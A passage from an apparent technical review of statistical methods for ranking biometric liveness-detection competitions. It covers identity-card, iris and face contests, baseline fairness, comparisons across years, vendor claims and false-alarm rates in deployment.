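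$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j}\bar R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

For the six models of 2024, the squared average ranks add up to 86.375, so

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12\times 4}{6\times 7}\,(86.375 - 73.5) = 14.7.$$

The 5% critical value for five degrees of freedom is 11.07, so the test rejects the assumption that all six models are equally good. This critical value is only a rough approximation here, because Demšar's rule of thumb requires more than ten datasets. A less conservative version of the statistic, which Demšar also describes, gives 8.35 against a critical value of 2.90 and also rejects the assumption.

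However, this conclusion mostly reflects the poor results of FRIFE and SecureID. Comparing only the other four models lowers the statistic to 2.1, far below the critical value of 7.81, so the country results give no evidence of a difference among those four.

After a significant Friedman test, the Nemenyi test shows which pairs of systems differ. Two average ranks must differ by at least the critical difference,

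$$\mathrm{CD} = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is 2.850 for six systems at the 5% level. With four countries, the critical difference is $2.850\sqrt{42/24} = 3.77$. The best and worst average ranks are only 3.5 apart, so the test does not separate a single pair, not even the winner from two models that did about as well as random scores. Demšar notes that the Friedman test can find a difference that the weaker follow-up test then fails to locate. The only conclusion in that case is that some of the systems differ.

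The formula also implies that a test would need about 910 countries to establish Anonymous_V1's lead of 0.25 in average rank over IDVC_V1. No competition can establish such a small lead by adding countries.

### An objection to tests on mean ranks

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to the Nemenyi test because its result for two systems depends on the other systems in the comparison. In one of their examples, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so a direct comparison shows no difference. Three other systems are then added, which all rank between A and B on the datasets where B wins but never where A wins. The average ranks of A and B are now 1.5 apart, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the test result is a significant difference.

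Other entrants can also hide a real difference between two systems. In a simulation with 20 datasets, B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and three other systems were much better than both. A sign test, which counts only how often each of the two wins, detected the difference 94% of the time. The mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time, because its critical difference grows with the number of entrants.

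The problem also occurs with real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on 54 datasets, each time alongside a different pair drawn from five others. The test found a significant difference between the two classifiers with seven of the ten possible pairs and none with the other three, though their own results were the same each time.

They recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes the relative size of the differences into account. Both use only the results of the two systems being compared. The advice is sound, but four countries are too few for either test to show a significant difference at the 5% level. Even if one model won in all four, both tests would give a p-value of 0.125. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six countries, with one model winning in all of them. If the organiser compares all 15 pairs of six models and applies the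 Bonferroni correction, the minimum rises to ten countries.

Demšar argues against counting a country as a tie when the difference there is too small to be significant. If A beats B on a thousand datasets, never by a significant margin, it is still very unlikely that A was lucky every time.

### Incode's lead in 2025

Tests across countries estimate whether a lead would hold in other countries. The organiser can use the thousands of cards in the test set to estimate whether a lead would hold with other cards of the same kinds from the same four countries. The closest result in the series is at the top of the 2025 open-set track, where Tapia and colleagues report an AV_Rank of 14.76% for Incode and 14.80% for their own Baseline 1.

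At an APCER of 1%, Incode rejected 1,152 of the 5,000 genuine cards (23.04%) and Baseline 1 rejected 1,182 (23.64%). With fixed thresholds, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.60 points. If the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.596^2 + 0.601^2} = 0.85 \text{ points}.$$

The difference of 0.60 points is only 0.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about half the time.

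But both detectors saw the same cards, and a worn or badly lit card can cause problems for both. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), an evaluation of language software, recommends a paired comparison for this reason, because comparing two separate intervals discards the correlation between the systems. For a fixed threshold, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores the cards on which the detectors agree. If $b$ genuine cards are rejected only by Incode and $c$ only by Baseline 1, then

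$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The published totals give $c-b = 30$, but not $b$ and $c$ themselves, which depend on how many cards both detectors rejected. The table shows three possibilities.

| Rejected by both | Only by Incode | Only by Baseline 1 | Standard error of the difference | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 272 (unrelated mistakes) | 880 | 910 | 0.85 points | 0.7 |
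| 800 | 352 | 382 | 0.54 points | 1.1 |
| 1,050 | 102 | 132 | 0.31 points | 2.0 |

Incode's advantage would be significant only if Baseline 1 also rejected at least 1,050 of the 1,152 cards that Incode rejected. This seems unlikely for two detectors with different networks and training data. The organisers could check the overlap from the scores for individual images, if they still have them.

AV_Rank decides the ranking, and it too has a standard error. A genuine card rejected at the loosest of the three thresholds is also rejected at the two stricter ones. Each card therefore has a penalty of 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on how many thresholds it fails, and AV_Rank is the mean penalty. For Incode, 76.96% of the cards have no penalty, 13.96% have 0.5, 6.52% have 0.8 and 2.56% have 1. These shares give Incode's AV_Rank a standard error of 0.40 points. The same calculation for the other entries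 gives their distance from Incode in standard errors, if the entries' mistakes are unrelated.

| Entry | AV_Rank | Points behind Incode | Standard error of the difference | Standard errors behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 14.80 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.1 |
| Baseline 2 | 15.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| Baseline 3 | 19.28 | 4.52 | 0.62 | 7.3 |
| IDVC | 67.80 | 53.0 | 0.71 | 75 |

Incode's lead over Baseline 1 is 2.3 penalty points across 5,000 cards. If Incode had rejected five more genuine cards at the strictest threshold, it would have come second. A paired test would not show a significant difference, because the lead would be less than one standard error even if the two sets of penalties had a correlation of 0.99. Incode's first place among the actual entrants is not in doubt, because IDVC is 53 points behind.

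### When many images resemble each other

Repeated images of one person probably have little effect on BPCER, because the 2025 test set has as many people as genuine images, although it has almost four attacks per person. Having only 20 card versions is a bigger problem, because the standard errors above are too small if a detector tends to fail on particular versions.

A common approximation is to multiply the variance by

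$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of images in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With 5,000 genuine cards in 20 versions, $m$ is 250. Even a small correlation of 0.02 then makes the variance six times as large and the standard error about 2.4 times. For the difference in BPCER100 between Incode and Baseline 1, the standard error would rise from 0.85 to 2.1 points.

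This can make an apparently clear result uncertain. In the 2025 fixed-data track, Dragons beat Idiap by 3.1 points on AV_Rank, which is 5.3 standard errors if all 8,000 cards that count as genuine in that track are independent. With 400 cards per version and a correlation of 0.02 between cards of the same version, the lead is only 1.8 standard errors. The true correlation is unknown. When comparing two detectors, it should reflect how much the difference between them varies from version to version, since a version that is equally hard for both does not affect their order. Publishing each team's errors by card version would let readers check this variation.

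### Ranking the entries many times

A formula for the standard error is less practical when the score depends on estimated thresholds and there are many entries to rank. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, in which the organiser repeatedly draws a new test set from the old one and ranks the entries again:

1. Save every detector's score for every image.
2. Draw as many genuine images as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and do the same for the attacks. Some images appear several times and others not at all.
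3. Set each detector's thresholds again on the drawn attacks, and calculate its AV_Rank.
4. Rank all the detectors and note their places.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. For each detector, report how often it took each place, and the range that remains after removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of its places.

The organiser must score all the detectors on the same draw, which keeps the comparison paired. If images within a group resemble each other, the organiser should draw whole groups. For example, a draw of 20 card versions would include all the genuine images and attacks for each version.

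The average ranks of 2024 make a small example, because four countries can be drawn in only 256 ordered ways and no simulation is needed. If a draw contains Chile twice, Guatemala once and Mexico once, the rank sums are 11 for Anonymous_V1, 8 for IDVC_V1, 9 for IDVC_V2 and 12 for Anonymous_V2, so IDVC_V1 wins. Over all 256 draws, the results are:

| Result | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous_V1 alone in first place | 136 | 53% |
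| IDVC_V1 alone in first place | 55 | 21% |
| IDVC_V2 alone in first place | 43 | 17% |
| Tie for first place | 22 | 9% |

The winner by average rank ranks first without a tie in only about half the draws. Even that share may be too optimistic for other countries, because every draw comes from the four countries the organisers chose.

### Experience from medical competitions

Organisers of medical image competitions have examined this problem for longer. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, drew attention to how much a ranking can depend on which test cases are chosen and how scores are combined. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, found almost no attention to this uncertainty in the literature and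 released software for analysing it.

One example is RARE25, a 2025 contest on detecting early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the oesophagus. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 final entries and a hidden test of more than 26,000 images. The main score was the share of flagged images that showed neoplasia, at a threshold that caught 90% of the images with neoplasia. The official winner, IMSY, came first in 60.0% of 1,000 bootstrap draws, the team UT in 30.0% and Jmees-inc in 6.9%.

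The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of images. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms over all thresholds. By that score, UT came first in 58.0% of draws, MEDAI in 40.2% and IMSY in almost none.

The 60% probably makes the result look less certain than the full test would, and it is not the probability that IMSY had the best system. Jaspers and colleagues kept all 23,176 normal images in every draw but drew only about 232 of the 3,232 images with neoplasia, to match the rarity of neoplasia in practice. Chance variation from the images with neoplasia is about 3.7 times as large with 232 as with 3,232. However, they drew individual images, so if many came from the same patients, the results would vary more between groups of patients than they do in the bootstrap. An organiser can avoid the extra variation from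 small draws by drawing the full number of rare images and giving each a lower weight in the score.

A ranking can also be very stable. In *LNQ 2023 challenge*, Dorent, Khajavi and colleagues (2024) describe a contest in which six teams marked lymph nodes in 100 scans. They ranked the teams on each scan by two measures, then averaged the ranks. The winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap draws, with an average rank of 2.1 against 2.6 for the next team. A difference of 0.5 in average rank is convincing over 100 patients but would mean almost nothing over four countries. An identity-card competition can't rank detectors on single images this way, because BPCER is only defined for a group of images, but it could rank them on many card versions.

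Dorent and colleagues measured stability with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The middle half of their draws had values between 0.87 and 1. Six teams form 15 pairs, and one reversed pair gives $(14-1)/15 = 0.87$, so in most draws at most one pair changed places. That pair was probably often the teams in fourth and fifth place, which both had an average rank of 3.9.

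### Where the bootstrap is unreliable

The ordinary bootstrap works poorly for entries that are equally good, which are often the ones an organiser most wants to compare. A tiny change in score can reverse their order, and the bootstrap draws tend to repeat whatever order the original sample produced by chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), on rankings of language models, explains that the usual mathematical justification for the bootstrap fails at such ties. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with ties. A method that corrects for the number of comparisons reached 98% even with ties.

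According to *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), the usual intervals for ranks are guaranteed to be valid only for a single calculation after all the items have been scored, not for repeated checks as results arrive. An organiser who stops collecting images once the favourite is significantly ahead would declare a clear winner too often. The simplest protection is to fix the size of the test beforehand and calculate the intervals once, on the final entries.

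### How to report a tie

In rare cases, two detectors get exactly the same score. In 2024, Asmodeus's two models both failed, and Tapia and colleagues listed them in seventh place. For average ranks, Demšar gives tied systems the mean of the places they occupy, so each Asmodeus model would get 7.5. Dorent and colleagues gave tied teams the better place. Either rule can work, but the organiser has to announce it in advance because the choice changes the average ranks.

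The organiser can name joint winners when entries' scores differ by less than the uncertainty. In *Touchstone Benchmark*, a comparison of programs that outline organs in CT scans, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) named two joint winners on one test set and two others on another. They also used colour to mark every program whose result was not significantly different from the best, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The larger test set had 5,160 scans, so a tie there was much stronger evidence of similar performance than a tie on a small test would be.

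Failing to find a significant difference between two systems does not prove that they are equal. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for systems that continue stories, found no significant difference for 14 of the 31 pairs of adjacent systems in its table, but its ranking does not group them into tiers. Suppose only differences of more than 1.5 percentage points are significant, and A, B and C have error rates of 10%, 11% and 12%. A can't be separated from B, nor B from C, but A is significantly better than C. Putting all three in one tier would hide that difference. It is better to mark which entries can't be separated from the leader and publish the interval for each difference.

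The 95% interval for the difference between Incode and Baseline 1 runs from about 1.2 points in favour of Incode to 1.1 points in favour of Baseline 1. This doesn't yet account for repeated card versions or uncertain thresholds. If the interval stays that narrow after those corrections, a reader who considers two points unimportant can treat the detectors as equivalent, but one who cares about half a point needs a larger test.

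A fair table would therefore list Incode first, mark Baseline 1 and Baseline 2 as not separable from it, and give each entry's range of places. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), on a contest for detecting errors by AI models that describe images, gives such ranges next to the scores, and the probability that each system outranks the next. If only one entry can win a prize, the rules should name a tie-breaker, such as the APCER on the worst species or the processing time per image, before the competition opens.

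## Comparing with the organisers' baseline and with earlier years

A baseline is a reference system that the organiser runs on the same test data as the entries. It helps readers judge whether an error of 15% is good or bad for that test. If the baseline stays unchanged for several years, comparing its error from year to year also shows whether the test has become harder.

How much a team proves by beating a baseline depends on how the organiser built that baseline. An old network with default settings is easy to beat, but even a team with a better method can find it almost impossible to beat a baseline trained on material from the same source as the test.

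### The 2024 baselines

For the first identity-card competition, Tapia and colleagues trained three baselines on up to 323,000 images. The table shows their AV_Rank in percent, alongside the best entry in each column.

| System | All countries | Chile | Guatemala | Panama | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 9.10 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 14.45 | 16.10 |
| Baseline 2 | 16.18 | 3.71 | 14.49 | 26.37 | 3.16 |
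| Baseline 3 | 19.90 | 5.61 | 25.98 | 21.77 | 11.31 |
| Best entry | 74.30 | 4.34 | 41.25 | 37.58 | 76.94 |

No entry came near the baselines overall, but the baselines had three advantages. The organisers produced both the private training images and the test images in-house, from documents of digital users. They made the attacks in both sets under the same conditions, and both sets included Chilean cards.

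The Chilean cards in the private training set explain little of the gap. That set also covered Spain, Argentina and Costa Rica, but none of the other three test countries, and all three baselines still beat every entry on cards from those three.

The attacks don't explain most of it either. Baseline 2 trained only on public attacks and still scored 16.18%, 7 points worse than Baseline 1. That gap is a rough estimate of how much the organisers' own attacks helped, although Baseline 1 also trained on far more attacks. In Mexico, Baseline 2 was 13 points better.

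All three baselines used the same private images of genuine cards. These may have helped because they show many real cards, which few teams had, or because they reached the organisers by the same route as the test images, perhaps through the same capture software and compression. The Chilean results support the first explanation. The company IDVC, which had its own private Chilean data, beat Baseline 3 there and came within a point of Baseline 2. An outside team with enough images of the relevant cards could apparently match a baseline without getting them from the same source.

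Evidence from one country is weak, though. The organisers could test this by running their baselines on cards collected by another company. If Baseline 1's error rose from 9% to 40%, most of its lead would have come from the shared source.

The baseline in the 2025 fixed-data track is a fairer comparison, because Tapia and colleagues trained it only on the images that every team received. Two of the eight teams beat it.

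### Baselines and a later challenger in LivDet-Iris 2020

*Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* describes a similar problem in the competition's 2020 edition. The University of Notre Dame and Michigan State University supplied three baselines, and the organisers also ran three open-source detectors. The teams behind these systems had access to the test set, but each declared that it had not used the set for training.

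A declaration of this kind covers the test images but not their source. One of the Michigan State baselines was trained partly on a Warsaw dataset of dead people's irises, which also supplied the 1,094 cadaver images in the test. Even if no image was in both the training and test sets, the baseline had an advantage over any entrant without that dataset. An organiser should exclude such a baseline from the comparison, or at least leave the affected attack species out of its score.

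The winning entry accepted 59.10% of the attacks and rejected 0.46% of the genuine irises, a mean error of 29.78%. In *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Boyd, Speth and colleagues (2022) later combined three detectors and beat it by a wide margin on the same benchmark. One detector uses a neural network that learns to reconstruct images of live irises, and a second network that uses what the first has learned to recognise attacks. The other two are an existing deep network and a detector based on hand-designed texture measurements.

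The result shows that much lower errors were possible on this test, but not that the combined detector would have won in 2020. By the time of the study, the competition paper had named all the attack species, and three of the five researchers had helped organise the competition. Their image collection includes cadaver irises from the same Warsaw dataset as the test, with the same number of bodies (42) and the same maximum time since death (369 hours). Unless they left these images out when training for the comparison, about 15% of the test attacks came from a dataset their detector had trained on.

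The study's other experiments are a better guide to performance on unseen attacks. Boyd and colleagues trained detectors on every attack type except one and tested them on the one left out. The algorithms that did best on familiar attacks, including some that had done well on the LivDet-Iris 2020 test, failed badly on several of the types left out of training.

### Progress from 2024 to 2025

In their second paper, Tapia and colleagues conclude that detection on identity cards is improving, because the best AV_Rank fell from 74.30% to 14.76%. They describe the test set as unchanged. If the older systems were also unchanged, they should have scored the same in both years.

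| System | AV_Rank, 2024 paper | AV_Rank, 2025 paper | BPCER100, 2024 paper | BPCER100, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 9.10 | 14.80 | 14.96 | 23.64 |
| Baseline 2 | 16.18 | 15.29 | 24.40 | 22.68 |
| Baseline 3 | 19.90 | 19.28 | 28.58 | 27.64 |
| Best 2024 entry | 74.30 | 74.30 | 90.70 | 90.70 |

The figures for all three baselines changed in 2025, while those for the best 2024 entry stayed exactly the same. So either the test set or the baselines were different in 2025.

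The growth in the stated number of images suggests that the baselines' results changed because the test set did. The organisers probably added the 3,000 plastic cards, which count as attacks in the open-set track. An APCER of 1% now allows about 189 accepted attacks instead of 159, so a detector that rejected nearly all of the plastic cards could reject slightly fewer genuine cards than before. Baselines 2 and 3 did improve slightly. Baseline 1 would have become worse if it accepted some of the plastic cards. An extrapolation from its 2024 results suggests that accepting about 4% of them at the strictest threshold would be enough to explain its new BPCER100.

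The baselines may differ because Baselines 2 and 3, unlike Baseline 1, had trained on the printed documents in MIDV-500 as attacks and may have learned from them to reject plastic cards. On this reading, the organisers copied the best 2024 entry's figures from the old paper without rerunning the entry.

Alternatively, the test set was the same and the 2024 paper gave the wrong total. The organisers would then have had to retrain the baselines. They write that they reused the same "configurations", which could mean the same training setup but not the same trained networks. Retraining from another random start can change a score, but it would be a little odd if it worsened Baseline 1's result by nearly 6 points and changed the other two by less than one.

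The best entry improved greatly on either reading. Even if the 2024 winner had rejected all 3,000 added cards, it would have had an AV_Rank of about 71% on the larger set, based on interpolation between its published error rates, which is far above Incode's 14.76%.

It is less clear that the field as a whole improved so much. Incode was not among the named teams in 2024, so its result may mainly reflect the entry of a company with a large archive. IDVC, which competed in both years, improved from 77.65% to 67.80%. The median team's best score fell from 95.5% to 76.4%, but the 2025 table lists only five of the seven participants in the open-set track. If the other two did worse than the median, the median for all seven was 85.8%.

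The uncertainty also affects the claim that Incode beat the baselines. Its lead over Baseline 1 in 2025 was already too small to be statistically significant, and Incode is 5.7 points behind the 9.10% that Baseline 1 scored in 2024. If the test set was unchanged, as the organisers write, their own 2024 baseline has the best result on it in either year.

### The 2026 results

Incode won both tracks of the third edition, which added passports. Tapia and colleagues give the winning AV_Ranks, and Incode gives some of the equal error rates on its website. All figures in the table are percentages.

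| Result | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data track: winner's AV_Rank | 40.48 | 27.82 |
| Fixed-data track: winner's EER | 11.34 | 8.42 |
| Fixed-data track: median EER | 23.2 | about 24 |
| Open-set track: winner's AV_Rank | 14.76 | 68.71 |

In the fixed-data track, the winner did better than the previous year's winner, but the median team did no better than the previous year's median. The training images were new and the documents included passports, so the median team may have been better but faced a harder task. The additional teams may also have been less experienced.

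In the open-set track, the winning AV_Rank score was 68.71%, more than four times as high as in 2025. Facephi, which co-organises the series, writes that results have improved year after year, with error rates falling in both tracks. By AV_Rank, this is wrong for the open-set track, where the winning score was better than the 74.30% of 2024 but worse than in 2025.

Facephi also presents the gap between the two tracks in 2026 as evidence that detection becomes much harder outside the laboratory. But in 2025 the gap was reversed, with the open-set winner having by far the lower score, so something specific to 2026 must have changed.

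**A harder test.** The test may have been harder in this track. The competition paper's abstract mentions "heterogeneous attack scenarios across different domains", and Facephi promised images from real verification processes in its call for entries. However, under the rules that IJCB published before the contest, the two tracks would share one hidden test set, with genuine cards from volunteers. If the organisers kept to that plan, harder images alone can't explain the gap, because Incode scored 27.82% on the same images in the other track. The different treatment of plastic cards could explain part of the gap, since confusing them with real cards was enough on its own to give an AV_Rank of about 75% on the 2025 test set.

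An otherwise perfect detector has an AV_Rank of 80% if it scores 6% of the attacks as more likely to be genuine than every genuine document. Missing a new kind of passport forgery could therefore produce a score like 68.71%. Rejecting genuine passports would have a smaller effect. Even if Incode's detector rejected every genuine passport, passports would have to make up 63% of the genuine documents to give that score, assuming the detector performed on cards as it did in 2025.

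Incode's detector may have become worse at the competition's task. Incode writes that it entered its production model, and it may have changed that model since 2025. A change that helps with its customers' documents could hurt on the competition's.

A misprint is unlikely, since the organisers' abstract, Facephi and Incode all give the same figure.

The baselines are the best way to choose between these explanations if the organisers ran the same trained networks in both years. If Baseline 1 went from 14.80% to around 70%, the test became much harder. If it stayed near 15%, the problem lay with Incode's detector. The baseline rows are therefore the most useful to check first in the results table, followed by the errors for passports and for each attack species.

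The public statements conflict even on who won that comparison. According to the abstract, Incode outperformed "some baselines", while Incode writes that it outperformed all established ones. If the abstract is right, at least one of the organisers' systems may have scored below 68.71%, despite any advantage from its training data. Incode also calls itself the only team to beat the open-set baseline "in all three years the competition has run". The 2024 competition had no separate tracks, and every baseline beat every entry on the pooled images, so this can only mean that no other team has beaten the baseline in any of the three years.

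### LivDet-Iris since 2013

The longer history of LivDet-Iris shows how misleading a series of winning scores can be. The table gives the best results the organisers list for each edition up to 2020, and the last column is the mean of the two error rates.

| Year | Attack species | Competitors | APCER | BPCER | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Prints, patterned contact lenses | 3 | 5.7% | 28.6% | 17.2% |
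| 2015 | Prints, patterned contact lenses | 4 | 5.48% | 1.68% | 3.6% |
| 2017 | Prints, patterned contact lenses | 3 | 14.71% | 3.36% | 9.0% |
| 2020 | Five species | 3 | 59.10% | 0.46% | 29.8% |

The mean error fell sharply in 2015 but rose in both later editions, and by 2020 it was eight times its 2015 level. This is partly because the attacks became harder. In 2017 and 2020, the organisers did not disclose every attack type in advance. Errors can be much lower when the attacks are easy. In MobILive, a 2014 contest that used only printed irises, the best mean error was 0.25%.

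But the three new species cannot account for most of the increase in 2020. The organisers weighted APCER by the number of images, and only 1,716 of the 7,101 attacks used the new species. The winner accepted about 4,197 attacks. Even if those included all 1,716, it also accepted about 2,481 of the 5,385 prints and contact lenses, or 46%. In 2017, the best APCER on those two species was 14.71%.

The operating point probably explains part of this. The 2020 winner rejected fewer genuine irises than any earlier winner, and a stricter threshold would have stopped more attacks. The organisers also supplied new training data in the first three editions but not in 2020. Each edition had only three or four competitors, so the best score depends heavily on who enters.

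The comparison between years also depends on which test is chosen from each year. The table gives the best 2017 result with a different sensor. For familiar attacks and genuine images, both error rates were below 1%, and using those rates instead would make 2017 the best year of the series.

The series has continued, and Biometric Update's IJCB news page reports that the company Dermalog won the 2025 edition with the highest accuracy. That result compares Dermalog with the other entrants that year but does not show whether detectors have improved since 2020.

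### Making the years comparable

The change in the winning score from one year to the next has two parts. The difference between the new and old winners' scores on the new test measures progress. The difference between the old winner's scores on the new and old tests measures how much harder the test has become. Calculating either part requires running the old winner on the new test.

The organiser should keep the best entries exactly as the teams submitted them and run them on each new test set. According to IJCB, the identity-card organisers deleted the 2025 entries, but they could keep future ones if the teams agreed. They can also freeze their own baselines by keeping the trained networks as well as the training recipe. Before each use, the organiser should run a frozen system on a few old images and check that the scores match the original ones, because newer software or hardware can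 change them.

A frozen system can't adapt to new document types, so it may do badly on passports only because nobody trained it on any. Results for old and new document types should appear separately, or the test will look harder than it is for a developer who has passports to train on.

In 2020, LivDet-Iris planned to keep its test set on BEAT, an online evaluation platform where researchers could run new detectors without seeing the images. This lets everyone measure progress on one fixed test, but the comparison becomes less fair over time as developers learn which attacks the test contains and collect similar ones.

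An organiser who wants to change the test each year can keep part of it the same. A thousand genuine cards with their attacks would be enough to detect a change of about 5 percentage points in BPCER, but not the gap between two close competitors. The organiser should report results on this subset separately and give no feedback on it during the competition.

The subset must also stay out of public datasets. When Boyd and colleagues combined the available iris collections, 341,416 of the 800,206 images were duplicates, because new versions of a benchmark often contain the old ones, as with the LivDet-Iris test sets. A team that trains on last year's published test would have an unfair advantage on any images reused this year.

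Each test set should have a version number and a count of its images by country, document type and species. Relabelling 3,000 plastic cards should create a new version, even if no image changes. The organiser can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files and labels, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single image or label. The organiser can then prove later, without revealing the images, that two editions used the same set.

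The baselines need version numbers for the same reason. Every score in a results table should list the versions of the system and test set that produced it. With those in the 2025 table, readers could have seen whether Baseline 1 had changed, and whether the organisers had rerun the best 2024 entry or copied its earlier scores.

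## What a good place says about a detector in use

Buyers often first hear of a competition from the winner's press release, which gives a place and one favourable figure. A buyer or reviewer can examine such a claim by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the organisers' paper support the claim, and did the company enter the product it now sells?
2. Who else competed, and who stayed out or stayed anonymous?
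3. With the buyer's own share of attackers, how many genuine customers would the detector reject for each attack it stops?
4. Which capture conditions and attacks did the test leave out, and how long did each check take?
5. Has anyone tested the whole product with real users?

### Checking a winner's claims

DERMALOG (2025), a German biometrics company, announced after the iris competition LivDet-Iris 2025 that it had come first in every category and reached "99.99 percent accuracy". The company states that this percentage is for one of three tasks, recognising modern textured contact lenses. It gave no figures for the other two. According to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025), the organisers concluded in a preprint that detectors can now recognise advanced contact lenses but that the other two tasks remain difficult. One of these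 used attacks that the payments company PayEye had seen or expected, such as paper prints, e-book readers and doll eyes. The other used software-morphed irises. A payment service should therefore ask Dermalog for its error rates on the PayEye task.

The other half-dozen entries came from universities. Dermalog was the only participant in the test of complete systems, so one of its first places was guaranteed.

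A win with one product is also weak evidence about a company's other products. In *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024), a face camera from Dermalog accepted 3 of 10 high-quality masks. In the fingerprint competition covered by *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026), Dermalog's program accepted about 98% of conventional fakes in one challenge, while a program of the same name accepted only 1% to 3% in another challenge with the same two scanners. The paper does not explain the difference, so a buyer would have to find out which version is on sale.

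Incode won both tracks of the 2026 identity-card competition, but its claims about the baselines conflict with the organisers' papers. Tapia and colleagues report that it beat only "some baselines" in 2026, and no entry beat any baseline on the pooled images in 2024.

Incode entered its production model in the 2026 open-set track, where the winning AV_Rank was 68.71%. BPCER100 is never lower than AV_Rank, so at an APCER of 1% the model must have rejected at least 68.71% of the genuine documents, too many for any bank to accept.

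Two of the company's arguments don't follow from the results either. Incode concludes from the wide spread of scores in the fixed-data track that access to data is not the deciding factor. But every team in that track had the same data, so the results can't show how much data matters. Incode also says that in production it controls the capture conditions, the mix of documents and the attack methods. It may well control how customers photograph their cards, but attackers choose their own methods.

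Incode also won the video category of LivDet-Face 2026, a competition for face detectors. It reported an ACER, the mean of the two error rates, of 4.74%, compared with 8.94% for "the next-closest of eleven competing teams". Eleven teams entered the competition as a whole and submitted 11 video programs in total, so if any team submitted more than one, fewer than eleven competed in the video category. In 2024, one university team submitted three of the seven video programs.

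The lead is still large, but an ACER of 4.74% could mean an APCER of up to 9.5%. The anonymous 2024 winner had a slightly lower ACER of 4.13%, although the 2026 test included a new kind of mask and may have been harder.

### Who enters and who stays anonymous

A ranking covers only the detectors entered in it. A company with a good reputation risks more by entering than an unknown company does, and one that expects a poor result can stay away. First place may mean only that a detector beat a few others. In the fingerprint competition, three participants submitted programs for ordinary scanners, and there was only one entry for fingers photographed by phone.

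At LivDet-Face 2024, teams could present their results anonymously, and an anonymous team won both the image and the video category, so buyers don't know whose product to ask for. They can consider the runner-up for images, IDLiveFace, which had an ACER of 5.53% against the winner's 4.93%. It might suit some buyers better, because it accepted 0.46% of the attacks, while the winner accepted 8.52%, including 35% of the faces projected onto a flat surface. But IDLiveFace rejected 10.6% of genuine faces, against 1.3% for the winner.

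Teams also drop out. Half of the teams that registered for the first two identity-card competitions submitted no valid entry, and the 2025 open-set table lists only five of that track's seven participants. Some teams probably had technical trouble, but a team can also see a poor score on a live leaderboard and leave. If weak entries disappear, the published results make detectors look better than those on the market are overall.

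Organisers can limit this by announcing in advance that teams must choose at registration whether to be named, and that they will publish the result of every entry they score. Strict rules may discourage some companies from entering, so organisers could allow anonymity but state whether each unnamed entrant is a company or a university.

### How many alarms would be right

Attacks make up a far larger share of competition test sets than of the applications a bank receives. In the 2025 open-set track, Incode's detector had a BPCER of 9.08% at an APCER of 5%. Suppose a bank uses it at that threshold for 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are attackers. The detector catches 95 of the attacks and misses five. It also rejects 9.08% of the 9,900 genuine applicants, or about 899 people. Only 95 of its 994 alarms (9.6%) are correct.

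If $\pi$ is the share of applicants who are attackers, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{APCER})}{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{APCER}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{BPCER}}.$$

The same two error rates give very different results as $\pi$ changes:

| Attackers among 10,000 applicants | Attacks caught | Genuine applicants rejected | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 907 | 1.0% |
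| 100 | 95 | 899 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 817 | 53.8% |

The competition's images included 18,851 attacks and 5,000 genuine cards, and 97.5% of the alarms on them were correct. That percentage would be much lower in a bank, where attacks make up a far smaller share of the cards.

The detector is still useful, because the share of attackers among the applicants it accepts falls from 1% to about 0.06%. But the bank should treat an alarm as a reason for a second check, not as proof of fraud. At five minutes per check, 994 alarms would take a clerk about 83 hours.

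Catching every attack would raise the share of correct alarms only from 9.6% to 10.0%, while halving the BPCER would raise it to 17.4%. When attackers are rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the BPCER. These figures assume that the error rates in use match those in the competition, but the organisers set the threshold using the test labels, which the bank can't do.

### Capture conditions and processing time

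*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology test runs programs on a fixed collection of samples, a scenario test collects new samples from people in a simulated setting, and an operational test takes place in real use. Most competitions for detectors are technology tests, which are cheap and easy to repeat but don't test what happens when a customer photographs a card or a face in a dim kitchen.

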